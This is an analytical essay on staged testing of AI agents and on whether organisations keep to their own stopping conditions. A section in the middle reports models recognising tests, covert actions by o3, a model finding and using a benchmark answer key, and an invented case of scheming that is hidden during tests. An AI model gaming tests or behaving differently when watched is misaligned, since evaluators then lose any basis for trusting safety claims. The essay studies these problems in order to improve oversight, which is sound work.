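A log of these events also gives a rough idea of how likely new surprises are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the number of cases. If staff saw eight kinds of unlisted event in 300 requests, six of them only once, the chance that the next request brings a new kind is about 6/300, or 2%. The retailer could delay the next stage until the estimate is below 1%. The estimate doesn't indicate how bad the next surprise will be, and it is based only on events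 that staff noticed.

Caps also limit some unlisted harms, but each cap limits only the quantity it counts. The $60,000 limit on refunds does not protect the customer with the heater. The limit of 300 requests also limits how many customers can receive dangerous advice. A list of permitted actions protects against unlisted harms better than a list of forbidden ones. If the software lets the agent only read one order, send one message and make one payment, it blocks every other action, including those nobody thought to forbid.

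*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter remedy for AI evaluations. Developers would have to publish their assumptions, including that they have considered every relevant threat, and halt development if they could not justify them. Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can yet justify this assumption for systems that act autonomously, so a strict version would stop most work on capable agents. That seems right when nothing limits the possible harm, as with a hacking agent on the open internet, but excessive for an agent that can make at most 300 small payments.

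Testers can also list a hazard and then wrongly dismiss it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers connected the model to better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A plan should therefore keep the safeguard for a grave hazard even when the system has failed every test of its ability to cause that hazard.

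### Harms that arrive late or fall on outsiders

AISI's cyber evaluation in July 2026 did not measure what the agents did to outsiders, and the accounts and instructions that one agent left online affected later runs. A check after each run would probably have caught this early. Staff could have listed every outside address the agent contacted and every account it created, message it sent and file it left behind. They could then have removed what was left and written to the people affected before starting another run. They would have to compile the list from network records, because an agent that uses false identities can't be relied on to report its contacts. In a second check a month later, staff would look for accounts still in use and replies that arrived late.

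Medical researchers know in advance that some harms will appear late. For example, the MASAI researchers followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed, and they needed the comparison group to judge whether the count was high.

The longer a harm takes to come to light, the more requests the agent handles before the first warning. If a harm takes 20 working days to come to light and the agent handles 30 requests a day, the warning comes after about 600 requests. The retailer's stage ends after 300, so it would be over before any of its stopping conditions could respond to such a harm. The remedy is to wait between stages. If customers have 30 days to dispute a decision, the next stage should begin at least 30 days after the last request of the current one.

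Follow-up also has to reach people who don't complain. Two weeks after each refusal, staff could write to the customer and ask whether the decision was fair. If reviewers missed five wrongful refusals and 40% of customers reply, the chance of hearing from at least one of those five customers is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. One reply is enough to make the retailer re-examine the other refusals.

Harm spread thinly over many people is much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of customers normally never shop with the retailer again, and a cold or confusing conversation with the agent raises this to 25%. If 300 customers deal with the agent and 300 with staff, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, so a real difference of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. The retailer would need about 1,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a cap that keeps the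 test small to protect customers from large harms also makes small harms harder to detect.

Some effects never appear in customer records. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, points out that technologies affect people's lives beyond the uses their designers had in mind. Staff who only approve an agent's decisions may lose the ability to make them, which would leave them unable to take over during a pause. The retailer can check for this by having each person decide 20 requests a month without seeing the agent's answer, but only because someone thought of the problem. For outsiders nobody has thought of, the most the retailer can offer is a public address for complaints that reaches a person with the power to pause the test.

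### When the system or the world changes

Setting a stopping limit assumes that the hundredth case will test the same system as the first. But a supplier may update the model during the test, as Google's researchers did halfway through the AMIE study. The FDA handles such changes in medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. When the manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

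The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the version now in force is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together.

The list of changes can include retraining on new data to improve performance, accepting new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and some adjustments for particular groups of patients. It can also cover software that updates itself, for which the FDA suggests fixed boundaries. No change may alter the device's intended use. The table shows two hypothetical devices from the FDA's 2024 guidance and *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's webinar on that guidance.

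| Device | A change the plan permits | A change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms, if the software still detects nearly as many real cases as the original | A claim that the software predicts instability before it begins |
| An imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection, if accuracy stays above levels fixed in the plan | A different dose of the drug that makes the lesions visible |

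The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and tests each new version on data kept out of training. If the version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that under the August 2025 guidance, a change that misses the plan's criteria needs a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but selling a device with a significant change that departs from its approved plan is generally illegal.

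Manufacturers also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original catches small changes that add up, as do the fixed baselines in some AI labs' frameworks. Suppose the original alarm detects 90% of unstable patients, the plan allows a loss of two percentage points, and each update loses 1.5. The second update fails because it detects 87%, three points below the original.

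AI testers could copy most of this. Before the test, the retailer would list the changes it expects and what each one requires. In general, a changed version should return to the earliest stage whose evidence no longer applies to it.

| Change during the refund test | Where the test continues |
|---|---|
| The retailer removes one of the agent's permissions | The same stage, at once, with a check that ordinary refunds still work |
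| The retailer rewords the message that accompanies a refusal | The same stage, if 50 replayed requests produce the same decisions |
| The retailer changes its refund policy | The advising stage, after a new entry test under the new policy |
| The supplier replaces the model | The original entry tests, then 100 requests at a reduced limit |
| The agent gains a permission, such as changing delivery addresses | The hazard list, followed by a silent run |

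A new model, like a pause, restarts the error count but not the cap on total requests. Frequent updates make a test impossible to finish. The reduced stage takes about seven working days at 15 requests a day, so if the supplier replaced its model every week, the agent would never leave that stage. The retailer should ask for a fixed version for the length of the test, and postpone the test if the supplier refuses.

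Suppliers don't always announce changes. The retailer can watch for them by replaying the same 50 past requests every morning and comparing the decisions. If a new version decides 5% of requests differently, the chance of at least one difference among the 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This works best with requests that the old version always decided the same way, because decisions that vary without a version change will set off false alarms.

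The world can also change while the software stays the same. Customers may share a trick online, or a product recall may bring in thousands of requests unlike any in the entry test. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers what will trigger retraining, such as a drift in the data, and how they will monitor performance in use. The retailer could pause when the share of requests about one product doubles, before any errors appear. Judgements about risk can go out of date too, as AISI's acceptance of open internet access did, and even an expiry date on each permission can't help if the change comes the day after a review.

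### Models that recognise a test

Entry conditions rest on the assumption that a system that behaves well in a test will behave much the same in use. That assumption is weaker if the system can tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test.

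The researchers scored each model by how well it separated test transcripts from real ones. The score is the chance that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did best among that company's models. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The study's newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have stronger successors, which would probably score higher.

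These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they do it unprompted. The scores also depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written the transcript, even though this should have made no difference.

There is also evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises results that Anthropic obtained with a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking,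 found the answer key and used it.

Whether recognition changes behaviour matters more for a test plan, and the results conflict. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often the model then acted covertly.

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
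|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in reasoning models with published weights, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts that result with another, in which such thoughts made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In the evaluations in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely mentioned a test. The effect probably depends on the model and on the behaviour being tested. A refund agent has little reason to calculate refunds differently in a test, but it might be less likely to conceal something if it thinks it is being watched.

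If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found signs of unspoken recognition in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model stated. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can therefore reveal only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how a safety claim can fail when testing changes a model's behavior. The model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%, so it passes. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Running more test cases of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely. A bad result is still informative, because it shows that the model can do something harmful. Entry tests are therefore better at keeping a dangerous system out than at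 showing that a system is safe.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real material. In a silent run, the refund agent reads customers' actual messages, and the software can return the same confirmation it would give for a real payment. Testers can also keep their test cases private. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested, so publishing a plan could weaken its tests if the plan ended up in training data. The retailer can publish its error limits without publishing its test requests.

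Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity. Evaluators could then suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo would benefit from this access, but its argument is sound, because evaluators who see only a model's answers can't run that experiment.

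Evaluators should also be free to report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A plan could require this by counting such a test as not done, which leaves the entry condition unmet.

The first real stage provides a check on the entry tests. Suppose the agent made errors in 1% of test requests but makes them in 5% of real ones. The existing limit of four errors by request 100 would stop it about 74% of the time, and the later limits would catch most of the rest. This check works for frequent, minor errors, but it doesn't protect against a model that behaves well through the tests, the silent run and several hundred real cases, and then does one very harmful thing. Testers have to guard against that with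 restrictions that hold even when the model tries to get around them, such as a network with no route to the outside.

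## Whether organisations keep to the conditions they set

Testers can also write a plan and then depart from it. On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine with new voltage regulators could still power the reactor's cooling pumps while slowing down. They had planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of thermal power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. They ran it at about 200 megawatts, and the reactor exploded.

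*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, explains how this happened. The reactor had spent about 11 unplanned hours at half power, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up. Shortly after midnight the power fell to 30 megawatts, and the staff could not get it back to 700. They withdrew almost all the control rods, settled for 200 megawatts, and began the test about an hour after the power fell. When the power started to rise, inserting the rods probably made the surge worse, because a design flaw caused them to strengthen the reaction in the lower part of the core at first.

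The advisory group criticises the staff because they "did not stop and think" when they could not reach the planned power. The group advises that if a procedure turns out not to work, testing should stop while people evaluate the change through a process planned beforehand. The staff had nearly an hour to do this.

However, they had not broken a general rule against low power. The group's first report, in 1986, had mentioned such a rule, but the 1992 report found that none existed and that one should have. The 700 megawatts was a planned value, with no instructions for what to do if the reactor could not reach it. The later report also puts more emphasis on the designers' role. Engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods at another plant in 1983, and the chief design engineer had said that changes would follow, but nobody made them. That broken promise probably contributed at least as much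 to the explosion as the staff's improvisation did.

The staff had also switched off the emergency cooling system, with the chief engineer's approval, because the test procedure called for it. They left it off throughout the 11-hour delay. The IAEA group doubts that this affected the accident, but permission to disable a safeguard for a test should lapse when the test is postponed.

### How often medical researchers report what they planned

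Because a single disaster can't show how often organisations depart from the conditions they set, medical trials are a better source of figures. Anyone can compare a trial's registered outcomes with the published report.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing a guideline that requires reports to include every planned outcome and declare any change. Of the 67 reports, 58 (87%) broke the guideline. The researchers wrote to the journal about each of these, and the journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

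| Journal | Trials | Reports needing correction | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Readers can compare the documents themselves |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Left the trials' authors to reply |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Length limits can prevent a report from including every outcome |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship" |
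| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published the letters online and formally corrected one report |

The first reply would leave readers with a lot of work, since each comparison took the team between one and seven hours. Lack of space is not a convincing excuse either, because the reports left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes but added an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones each.

The 87% includes reports that omitted or added only a minor outcome. The share that left out at least one main outcome altogether is lower but still poor, at 13 of the 67 reports (19%). The project also measured reporting, not compliance with stopping rules. Sponsors probably take more care with stopping rules, because ignoring one can kill patients and lead a regulator to intervene.

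Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the report declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change outcomes. They declared two outcomes that they had added to their own study after planning it. But the trial reports declared only about 14% of their new outcomes, so readers couldn't tell whether researchers had added an outcome to improve the plan or to find a better result.

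### How AI developers changed their promises to halt

The frontier safety frameworks of AI developers began with the idea that a company would halt further development if a dangerous capability arrived before its safeguards were ready, as Painter (2025) describes in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Painter is policy director at METR, which helped to formulate the idea in 2023. Since then, three leading companies have changed what they promise.

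| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains critical even with safeguards | April 2025: require sufficient safeguards while developing a Critical model, with room to adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
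| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

Anthropic's change was the largest. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

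Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials ended. Anthropic also said that some safeguards planned for the highest levels might be impossible for a company to build alone.

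These are serious reasons, but the new promise is weakest where it would matter most, in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it expects this situation, yet it would only "strongly consider" pausing. The two conditions for a delay cover a race that Anthropic is clearly winning and one in which every relevant competitor is careful. In April 2026, the company clarified that it might also pause in cases the conditions do not cover.

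*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. The charge that Anthropic broke its commitments is too simple, because the company had always said it would revise the policy and it announced the revision openly, unlike the Chernobyl staff, who did neither. But anyone who relied on the original promise now knows that the company could withdraw it.

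An earlier and smaller revision deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed a security requirement just as it was about to apply. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of security, the company excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model, from the threats that level had to withstand. Its explanation, which may be right, was that the main danger came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk.

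### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

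Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to block only 91% and still be more protective than the rival, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, at a time when it is losing customers to the rival.

The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but in substance "not much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

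Google DeepMind gives a reason similar to Anthropic's, that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. According to Semafor, the chief executives of both companies have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. METR still found halting conditions in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in December 2025, so the company had not dropped them altogether.

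The original idea included an exception for the same problem. If a company believed that the world already faced intolerable risks and that stopping would make them worse, it could continue, but it would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter wants companies to spell out these duties. They would discourage companies from using the exception, since few want to announce that their industry has become intolerably dangerous. Anthropic has accepted the milder duty of publishing reports on any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

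### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic, which then still promised to pause, had the best score, 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

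The standard for putting development on hold is an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if it can't, the company should pause development or deployment until it can. Most frameworks fall short of this standard because they use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision.

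Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry gradually lower its standards.

The scores call for some caution because they reflect the researchers' judgement. They also measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But outsiders can hold a company only to conditions it has written down, so the low scores for vague wording are fair.

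### When a condition did stop the work

The clearest case of a framework slowing a developer is OpenAI's work on Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the unreleased model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

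OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August. Many tasks involving Astra also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

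It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the written condition. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI model had broken into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. That halt was a reaction to an accident. The slowing of Astra is better evidence that the framework had an effect, because Astra had not been involved in the break-in and OpenAI acted on preliminary test results.

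The pause was also partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic said its own guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Still, OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, while other developers remained free to continue.

Under a rule that came out of the episode, if OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't do so conclusively, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is right to require a pause when the teams are unsure, because a promise to "consider" pausing usually leads to more discussion instead.

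Written conditions can also work without causing a halt. Anthropic says its original policy made it build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not launch certain models without them. AISI's pause after its July 2026 evaluation is weaker evidence that written conditions work, because no written limit triggered it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would also rewrite its framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels it described. The company wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training as well as release. This was needed, because the model that broke into Hugging Face did so before any release. But the announcement came 11 days after the Astra finding, when OpenAI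 knew how the old conditions disadvantaged it.

### Revising conditions or sticking to them

People who write conditions for a new technology will get some of them wrong. Anthropic at first required a full set of tests every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that its teams were repeating tests when they should have been improving them. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on the internet as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it came to think that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. A company that could not make such changes would waste effort on poor tests and eventually stop respecting its own rules.

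The argument for binding rules is that a promise to stop matters only when a company has much to lose by stopping, which is also when it will find the best reasons to revise the promise. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He knew his judgement would fail when he heard them, so the ropes would work only if he could not untie them himself.

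Each argument is right about a different part of a condition. Methods of measurement should be easy to change, because better tests keep appearing. The duty to hold back when tests are unclear or safeguards are missing should be much harder to change, because new evidence about how to test a model is rarely a reason to do without safeguards. Anthropic revised its methods when it lengthened its testing interval, but it revised the duty to hold back when it withdrew its promise to pause.

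The best objection to this division is competition, which can make even a well-founded duty harmful. If a careful lab stops and a careless one takes its place, the public may be no safer. But a company that makes this argument should have to show that a particular rival is close behind with weaker safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have kept its promise and added an exception with the duties Painter describes.

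### What makes a promise costly to break

Publishing a condition is the easiest way to make it binding, because outsiders can then notice if it changes. They can see that Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, for example, because the company publishes a dated list of revisions. Publication was not enough in the medical trials, though. Their planned outcomes were also public, but most reports still departed from them because few people checked and the journals faced no penalty for ignoring those who did.

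Independent reviewers can check whether an organisation has kept to its conditions. Anthropic says that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, and the experts who review certain risk reports are free under their agreements with the company to publish their criticism. A reviewer who finds a broken promise can embarrass the company but can't stop a training run, just as a clinical trial's monitoring committee can only advise the sponsor.

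Regulators can act without a company's agreement, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. The state now also has a frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. As with Europe's Article 60, the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have separate documents for their legal obligations, so the law may not cover their more ambitious voluntary promises.

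If competitors followed the same rules, none could use the excuse that everyone else is going ahead. Oreskovic (2026) reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that OpenAI's chief executive had suggested a coordinated safety plan. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that month that AI development needed to slow down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

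OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 29 November in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future", calling for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor what a model does. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would judge when a model had reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A common measure would make it harder for a company to choose the test that suits it. But a model's skill at predicting text is only a rough guide to whether it can break into a network, so assessing that ability would depend largely on the other tests.

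The proposal does not set the first threshold or specify how to pass the check. It also leaves open who would verify the results, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) observes. Verification is probably the hardest part. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards, for example, applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor. Suppose there are four competitors and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting such evidence about each. If the chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An inspector with access to every lab might raise the chance for each to 95%, and for all four to 81%. Without an inspector, shared rules would depend on trust between companies that compete for the same customers.

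### A test for an honest revision

To judge a revision to a condition, outsiders can check whether the organisation made it before knowing the result the condition would apply to, and whether someone with no stake in continuing the test reviewed it. They can also check whether the organisation explained the reason, dated the change and kept the old wording available.

The test should be strict only for changes that loosen a condition. If testers discover a new danger, they should tighten the limit at once and complete the paperwork later. For example, OpenAI did not need to give advance notice before strengthening its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. If the rewritten framework also lets models continue where the old one would have stopped them, all four questions should apply to those parts, and OpenAI's knowledge of the Astra result would count against those changes.

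Anthropic's February 2026 revision does fairly well. The company dated and explained it and kept a list of earlier changes. It acted before it had reached the highest levels, although some models were already close to a threshold. The review is weaker, because the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can't block a change. Under the company's policy, the board only consults them before approving it. The May 2025 revision does worse because it came shortly before the stricter standard would have applied.

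At the retailer, suppose the refund agent has made six forbidden refunds after 240 requests, one short of the limit of seven. Two were for less than $5, and the payments manager proposes to stop counting refunds that small. The manager knows this would let the agent make three more errors before it stops, instead of one. The proposal still sounds reasonable, because nobody was thinking of such small refunds when they set the limit.

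If the team may forgive two errors whenever the count gets close to the limit, its real limit is nine. In a test with one review after 300 requests, raising the limit from seven to nine would cut the chance of catching an agent with a 3% error rate from 79% to 54%. The limit of seven should therefore stand for the rest of the stage. The manager can write down the proposal not to count refunds under $5 as errors, with its date and reason, and send it to the internal auditor without the current error count. If the auditor agrees that these refunds do too little harm to count, the new definition can apply from the next stage, or from the restart if the agent makes a seventh error before then.
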